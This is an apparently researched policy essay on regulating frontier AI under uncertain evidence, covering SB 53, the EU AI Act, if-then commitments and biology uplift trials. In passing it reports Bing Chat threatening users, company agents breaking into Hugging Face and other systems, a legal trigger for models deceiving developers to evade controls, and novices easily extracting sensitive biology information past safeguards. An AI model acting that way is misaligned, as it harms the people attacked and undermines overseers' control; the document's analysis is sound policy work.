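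Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Casper and his co-authors quote advice from a legal website warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible fault may create evidence for an opponent to use in court.

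Some effects are also easier to measure than others. Developers can readily find and remove models' openly hostile statements about a group, but the models still show subtler prejudice in the words and ideas they associate with that group. Tests can mislead too. One review found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was in general.

Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded, but those flights were weak evidence that it was safe. If the risk was one in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, a shuttle would complete nine flights safely about 91% of the time.

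Researchers' backgrounds and funding may influence what they look for. Most AI research comes from a few countries, and tests that concentrate on Western ideas of race and gender can miss caste prejudice in India. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) cites an analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any possible negative effect. She also cites a 2020 study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. However, the 100 papers date from 2008 to 2019, before AI safety had become a large field, so they may not reflect research today.

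Casper and his co-authors apply the same scrutiny to the people who called for a high evidentiary standard in 2024. Five of the seventeen signatories, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, listed only their academic posts even though they had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. According to a note added in October 2024, some signatories had other affiliations, which were not named. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties do not refute the signatories' argument.

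The bias argument shows that a lack of evidence should reassure governments less than it would if researchers could look everywhere, but it doesn't show what the missing evidence would be. Selective disclosure can also exaggerate a risk, since a company may gain from making its model sound powerful. If someone treats every gap as a sign of hidden danger, no finding could count against them. Casper and his co-authors avoid this mistake by separating two kinds of rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, such as duties to document and report, because those rules help fill the gaps.

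### Tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone

Industries have delayed regulation before by demanding more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* includes three anonymous quotations for readers to identify. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965, another is from a letter that Lofgren and others wrote against SB 1047, and the third is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change. The quotations are hard to tell apart, and all three say that the evidence does not yet justify action.

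The exercise shows that a reader cannot judge such a demand by its wording. Lofgren may still have been right, since an honest person who is unsure would write much the same thing. S. J. Green led research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay before breaking with the company. He later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because the same demand can stop a legislature from passing a useless law.

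The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the evidence, because nobody has a count of deaths from AI-designed pathogens or runaway agents. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely to get lung cancer as a man who didn't smoke. The doctor who testified a year later was casting doubt on deaths that researchers had already counted.

Fossil fuels are a closer match, because most of the damage still lay in the future when the industry began to fight regulation. But scientists had been measuring the rise of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and physicists had understood since the nineteenth century that the gas traps heat. Governments have no comparable theory for working out how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when METR's time horizon doubles. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would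 cause great harm without seeing one explode. They can do so because the physics is well tested, unlike the basis for forecasts about AI.

Bommasani and colleagues also say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. Hiscott notes as another difference that some AI leaders publicise the dangers of their own technology, though not necessarily out of altruism.

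Like tobacco and energy companies, AI developers can know more about a danger than the public does. Tobacco firms suppressed research on smoking, and the energy industry had internal documents on climate risk. A government can want access to what developers know without believing that AI is as deadly as cigarettes. The tobacco case also shows how long protection can take after harm is proven. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco products in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

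The response to ozone depletion is a better precedent for acting before harm has appeared. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most uses of these gases in spray cans in 1978. British scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, and governments agreed on a treaty to cut production two years later. The US ban was cheap because manufacturers could use other propellants, and it was based on chemistry that laboratories could check. But it was far from enough by itself, and most other countries waited to act.

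### A danger that did not appear

Scientists have also taken precautions against a harm that never came. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other researchers asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new method for joining genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease or cancer. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under strict containment. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976.

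Researchers then tested the fear. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The research caused no epidemic, and the institutes began to relax the guidelines within a few years. By 1982 diabetics in the United States could buy insulin made by altered bacteria. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 appeal but later regarded it as a mistake.

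In the worked example's terms, p turned out to be very low, but the scientists could not have known that in 1974, and they kept C low as well. The suspension lasted months and covered only some experiments, and the institutes could loosen their guidelines without an act of Congress. AI companies would find this harder to copy because they are competing for a very large market, while Berg and his colleagues were mostly academics who depended on public grants. The scientists could also test the main danger on mice, whereas nobody has an equally direct experiment for whether a more capable group of agents would take over the internet.

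## Laws that produce evidence and commitments tied to test results

Berg and his colleagues could test their fears in their own laboratories, but the companies that build advanced AI hold much of the evidence about it. Some researchers therefore want legislators to start with laws that make those companies collect evidence and share it. Others want companies to promise to take precautions if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. People can support either idea without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

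### Regulating how developers work

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* uses food to explain the difference between substantive and process regulation. Banning an ingredient is substantive because it limits what manufacturers may sell. Requiring them to print nutrition facts is a process rule. If the government is wrong about the ingredient, the ban takes a harmless product off the market, while labeling costs a little money and still lets people know what they are eating. Casper and his co-authors therefore accept poor understanding of AI as a reason to delay substantive rules but not process rules.

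They defend computing-power thresholds in the same way. They agree with critics such as Newsom that computing power is a poor guide to danger, so a law that uses it to block releases needs a careful analysis of costs and benefits. But if a law only requires developers to register large models, the worst result of a badly chosen threshold is some unnecessary paperwork.

In practice the two kinds of rule overlap. A duty to test a model before release is a process rule, but it also delays the release until testing is done. A law that holds companies to their own published safety plans turns those plans into limits on what the companies may do.

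### The fifteen objectives

Casper and his co-authors list fifteen ways for governments to get more evidence, none of which requires deciding which AI risk matters most. Under several of these proposals, a national institute would study risks and test models, and developers would register their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and document each model's intended uses, its size and the computing power used.

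Under other objectives, developers would assess the risks of their models and have an independent organisation do the same. They would also document how they plan to reduce those risks, protect a model from theft, shut it down in an emergency and monitor it after release.

The remaining objectives would help outsiders check what companies claim. Authorities would see the documents in full, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare companies' documents, so a developer that had tested less than its competitors would find it harder to defend itself. Governments would protect whistleblowers, make developers report serious incidents, and require labels on AI-generated content to help investigators trace it.

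Without a duty to keep records, a company may be legally safer if it writes nothing down about risks. Casper and his co-authors cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 decision in which a carmaker's internal communications about risk counted against it. If every developer has to keep records that outsiders can inspect, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down, and its best defence is to have dealt with the danger.

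In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The table counts their results.

| Jurisdiction | Yes | Partly | Only proposed | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, Britain and the United States each had an AI safety institute and nothing else on the list. The two American proposals came from Biden's executive order, which Trump had already revoked.

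The next table applies the same list to California, the US federal government and the EU in December 2026. The EU's scores are the same as in February 2025 because its AI Act was already law by then, although most of the Act's duties took effect later.

| Objective | California | US federal government | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of models | No | No | Yes |
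| Basic information on each model | Partly | No | Yes |
| Developer's own risk assessment | Yes | Proposed | Yes |
| Independent risk assessment | Partly | Proposed | Partly |
| Plan to reduce risks | Yes | Proposed | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | No | No | Yes |
| Security measures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use of computing power | Proposed | No | Partly |
| Shutdown procedures | Proposed | No | Partly |
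| Access to documents | Partly | Proposed | Partly |
| Comparison of documents in court | No | No | No |
| Labels on AI content | Partly | No | Partly |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly | Proposed | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Proposed | Yes |

California has made the most progress since the 2025 scoring, which did not cover individual states. "Partly" often means a law exists but leaves out much of what Casper and his co-authors wanted. For example, California requires labels on AI-made images, video and audio but not on text.

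The only federal measure already in place is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute, which works with companies that cooperate voluntarily. Most of the proposed measures come from a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the bill. Under the draft, licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check every six months whether the largest developers were following their published safety plans. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

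### The burden on companies

Opponents can argue that these objectives are too burdensome. Casper and his co-authors reply that producing documents burdens developers much less than restrictions do. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding work on the list, such as risk assessments. This second point is weaker for companies that never made such promises, though the federal draft and California's law both apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

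Companies may also have to comply with many slightly different laws. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained of "50 different state regulatory regimes". In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's attempts in the following year to override those laws was a statute.

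Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Casper and his co-authors would call all three process regulation. The bill could therefore preempt a state law that closely follows their advice.

That has become less likely since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

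### From the California report to SB 53

In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues finished the report that Newsom had requested when he vetoed SB 1047. They took a broad view of what counts as evidence but still found the evidence on several major risks inconclusive. They therefore recommended policies that would generate more of it, such as public disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. Under this approach, which they called "trust but verify", the government would rely on companies' expertise but have independent experts check their claims. Better reporting might make some new laws unnecessary, because existing regulators could deal with problems once they knew about them.

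Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, revised another of his bills, SB 53, to draw on these recommendations. The new version would require large companies to disclose their safety practices (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, July 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, limitations and the results of their safety assessments.

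Some of the evidence goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of AI. These summaries could be especially valuable because outsiders know little about companies' unreleased systems.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They have to report:

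- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- theft of a model, or loss of control over it, that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

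SB 53 is harder to update than some early drafts would have been, and Collingridge would probably have preferred those drafts for that reason. They let the Attorney General revise the definitions that decide which companies and models the law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that under the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

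### What SB 53 has produced so far

The attack on Hugging Face came just over six months after SB 53 took effect. It may not have counted as a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might still have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold, so that companies have to report more incidents like this one.

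California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not help if the developer fails to notice it.

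*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. He argues that nobody knows the full risk because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and had cooperated with his office, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). No court has decided who is right. If Bonta is right, a transparency law that had been in force for more than ten months had not given the state the information it needed about the year's best-known AI incident.

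SB 53 did more to make companies publish claims than to have anyone check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company follows its own framework and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects as whistleblowers. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

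Supporters see SB 53 as a beginning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma, because it gives legislators more evidence to use when they write the next one. But it also finds that California needs stronger evaluation and must ensure that the government learns of serious incidents.

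The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year from 2027. The first will come at least 15 months after Newsom signed the law. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the leading model would change about nine times in those 15 months.

### California's next proposals

In September 2026 Newsom asked for recommendations on stronger rules, and his administration released them in November. Many would produce more evidence. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and former employees and contractors would gain whistleblower protection. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

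Other recommendations would let the state limit the use of AI to design new AI and order a developer to shut a model down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control before ordering a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each shutdown, so this power would also produce some evidence.

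None of this was law when the recommendations came out. In late November, Newsom said he had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, also supports fuller incident reporting and a shutdown power.

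Opponents of process regulation have long warned that governments will overreach by using the information it produces to justify stricter laws and lawsuits. Casper and his co-authors accept that this can happen and harm companies, but they reply that stricter laws would follow only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not avoid knowing what its people are consuming.

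California moved from a disclosure law to a proposed shutdown power in 14 months, as the opponents would have predicted. But Newsom was mainly responding to attacks that had become public without SB 53, and he might well have asked for the same powers if the state had never passed a transparency law. A restriction that officials proposed because of something they learned from a company's reports would be a better test of the opponents' warning.

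### Europe, New York, Illinois and the White House

The EU can demand the most evidence. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

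A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign it have two to 15 days to first report a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. Most of this information goes to the Commission rather than the public, so outside researchers may learn little from it, but it could help a regulator notice that several developers had seen the same problem.

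New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it will produce few reports before then. Illinois's SB 315 shares the California law's main elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the three laws are so similar, companies will probably send Illinois much the same documents as they send California, and the main gain may be that more officials read them.

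On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors may learn a lot, but the public will benefit only if the companies let them publish their findings.

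### If-then commitments

A government that receives this evidence must still decide how to respond. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed making that decision in advance in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take a particular precaution if its model has a particular ability. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined Anthropic himself.

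In one of his examples, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The company then needs a threshold, such as how much the model has to improve a novice's chances, and a test of whether the model has reached it. The precaution might be to keep ordinary users from getting this help and to protect the model from theft. If the company cannot do this in time, it delays the release or stops development.

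People who disagree about how soon an AI ability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks it is decades away expects to do little more than run the tests, while someone who expects it next year gets a precaution that is ready when it arrives. In terms of the earlier worked example, good tests raise q, the chance of a usable warning, and preparation raises b, the share of the loss that late action prevents. Both make it more reasonable to wait. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary promises would serve as a trial run for regulation.

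Several companies had already made such promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

### Who sets the threshold

The companies have mostly set their own thresholds, which are quite different. Bommasani and colleagues quote two examples from 2025. Anthropic required stronger safeguards for a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google set its threshold for hacking at a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more.

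Google's threshold may be no easier to test, even though it sounds more exact, because nobody knows precisely what such an attack costs without AI. The word "significantly" leaves even more room for judgement. Each company also sets its own threshold and loses money if a model crosses it.

California's SB 53 currently leaves this choice to companies by letting each write its own framework. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under the November recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all large developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. This would make it harder for a company to choose a threshold that its next model is sure to pass.

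### Who checks the result

A company's own staff usually run the tests and decide what the results mean. Outside evaluators can help, but they depend on companies for access and sometimes for income. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers in order to get more work.

The panel that advised Newsom suggested that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and perhaps assign an auditor to each company. If the state assigns the work, an auditor that reports bad news does not risk losing a client. In September Newsom had also signed laws that create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations.

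The same few experts often move between government, research and industry, which makes independence difficult even with such rules. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report in 2025 and helped write Ziosi's 2026 report on how to implement SB 53. He is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Another of the 2026 authors has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. The report discloses all of these moves. They are a good reason for auditors to publish their methods, so that people without such ties can check them. They do not mean that the report's advice is wrong, and an office that has to judge AI incidents needs people who understand them.

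### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the strictest if-then commitments. The company promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. In May 2025 it followed a less demanding part of the policy by adding safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

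In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if the company lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for this change is that a pause by one company protects nobody if another soon releases an equally dangerous model. The careful company would also lose its influence over how the industry develops. But under the new policy, the commitment is weakest when competition is closest, which is also when companies have the most reason to skimp on safety. A significant lead is rare when the top model changes about every seven weeks. If every developer adopted the same condition, they could all agree that a pause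 was necessary without any of them having to pause.

OpenAI had already reserved a similar option in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which said the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies paused some training in 2026, but largely after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The pauses show that a company can stop when it has to, but they are weak evidence that if-then commitments work, because such commitments are meant to take effect before an incident occurs.

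SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a developer can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public therefore learns when a developer weakens a promise but cannot stop it. Such a law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less has less to be sued over. Competition is enough to explain Anthropic's decision, and there is no sign that SB 53 caused it. But any law that enforces only what companies choose to promise would still have this problem. A minimum standard set by the state or an agreement binding all the leading developers would avoid it.

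### When a test gives no clear answer

An if-then commitment also needs a rule for unclear results. Suppose a company has promised new safeguards if at least 30% of novices can carry out a dangerous procedure with its model's help. In a trial, six of 30 novices (20%) succeed. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%.

If the promise applies only when a test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, the company can release the model as it is. If the promise applies unless a test has ruled this out, the company has to add the safeguards. With 150 novices and the same 20% success rate, the plausible range would narrow to about 14% to 27%, and the company could release the model as it is under either rule.

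The two rules give companies opposite incentives for testing. A company that has to act only on clear proof of danger benefits from a small trial, which will rarely provide that proof, while a company that has to rule the danger out needs a large one. Anthropic followed the second, stricter rule with Claude Opus 4, although its safeguards cost far less than a pause would have.

The stricter rule becomes harder to follow as models improve. Once a model is close to a threshold, even a good trial may not rule out the danger, and by the time a larger trial has finished, the company may have a newer model to test. A company can keep adding extra safeguards to every model for years, but it would go out of business if it paused for that long. This may be why companies have found it easier to keep promises to add safeguards than promises to stop.

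## Biology: whether test results predict harm

When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it worried that the model might help someone make a biological or similar weapon. There was no recorded case of such an attack carried out with AI's help, and there was still none in February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Models do very well on biology tests but have caused almost no documented harm in the field, so the case for precautions depends on how well the tests predict harm.

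### Written tests

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, as Bommasani and colleagues reported. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the test, which has 322 questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. About three dozen experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models score 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

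The experts' scores are low partly because of the test format. Tests of this kind require people to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If mistakes are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get a seven-statement question completely right only about 21% of the time, while someone who judges each statement correctly 92% of the time will do so about 56% of the time. The models are clearly ahead, but the gap in knowledge may be much smaller than the gap in scores.

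The test involves no laboratory work and leaves out openly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent AI model, treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The report also gives results for a similar test on human pathogens. A score of 31% beats the median expert on that test, and every model in the report scored at least 48%.

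Companies can learn more from a low score on these tests than from a high one. A model that cannot solve an expert's problems probably cannot help a novice solve them either, so companies used low scores to help rule out danger. According to a METR post (2026) by a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial described below, this stopped working in early 2025, when models began to outperform the experts. Companies could no longer use the tests to show that a model was safe, but the high scores did not establish that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

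Some specialists test the models by asking them about attacks. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times report in which David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, describes testing one chatbot on a hypothetical attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. AI companies reply that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Relman's experience is some evidence against the first claim, because a search engine doesn't answer questions its user hasn't thought to ask. But Relman could tell good advice from bad, which a novice might not be able to do.

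### Novices at a computer

Uplift studies test how much a model helps the people using it. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the early studies had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic's own studies of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found that the models noticeably helped novices with tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision on Claude Opus 4. Such studies measure the quality of a plan without requiring anyone to carry it out.

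Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with results for experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

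This is a large effect, but only ten people did the written tests, and some participants had experience of evaluating AI models, which most novices lack. Models alone also often did better than novices using them. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half the score of the latest models alone. Some of that gap comes from newer models, but the participants evidently rejected or failed to elicit many correct answers. If people learned to use AI better, uplift on such tests could rise without any improvement in the models.

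### The laboratory trial

The largest study of what novices can do in a real laboratory is a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They all received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group they were in.

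The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

AI appeared to help more with single tasks. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the same people took part throughout, so the 22 results are not independent, and a few talented participants could have raised many of them.

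Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI makes success less likely. They put the probability that AI helps at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

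Neither side can claim much from this trial. Its data are compatible with AI having no effect, but also with AI more than doubling a novice's chances, so they don't establish that AI made no difference. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025. If AI had multiplied success on the core tasks by five, about 25 people in the AI group would have finished them, but only four did.

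### How large a trial would have to be

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group because they expected 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer finished, so the trial lost most of its power to detect a moderate effect. The next table shows roughly how many people a new trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, if 6.6% again finished without AI. It uses the standard formula and a one-sided test, as in the original trial.

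| If AI multiplies success by | Share who finish with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9% | 1,300 |
| 2 | 13% | 250 |
| 3 | 20% | 80 |
| 5 | 33% | 25 |

To confirm an effect of 1.4, researchers would need about 2,600 people in total. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, so a trial that size would cost about $32 million at the same cost per person. It would probably cost less, because most of the costs are fixed. Giving a smaller group more than eight weeks might be more practical, since a comparison requires fewer people when more of them succeed.

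Even a much larger trial would not capture everything a real attack involves. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. A real attacker would have to do much more, but might also have more time, stronger motives or an accomplice with training. The trial also provides no evidence about experts. METR expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

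### What has changed since 2025

Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Whether the result still holds depends partly on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and watching. If so, better chatbots might not help much more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

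The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong, and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. To the extent that bad advice was the obstacle, novices with current models should do better than those in the trial, but there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

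Companies will find it hard to close this gap before each release. METR points out that they usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. It suggests running a large trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. Until the next trial, a company might release a model that turns out to need stronger safeguards. METR considers that tolerable if the chance of misuse is low and the company can still tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do with open-weight models.

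Britain may produce some of the missing evidence. In autumn 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's tasks is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. To settle disputes about the companies' models, it will need to be free to publish results its funders dislike.

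### Acting without proof

Companies made their main decisions before any of this evidence existed. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which is its threshold for "High" risk. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

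Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the Active Site trial, with its safety filters off. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic's precaution was needed, but it doesn't rule that out either, because the data are compatible with a doubling of novices' success, which might well count as significant help. Anthropic could not have waited for the results, which came out nine months after the model's release.

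In 2026 Anthropic continued to treat its first threshold, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, as reached. In its June 2026 system card, a report of test results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the second threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic had declined to make the same judgement about Opus 4 and the first threshold. Outsiders have little evidence to check the Mythos 5 judgement against, because the only large laboratory trial involved novices using established methods.

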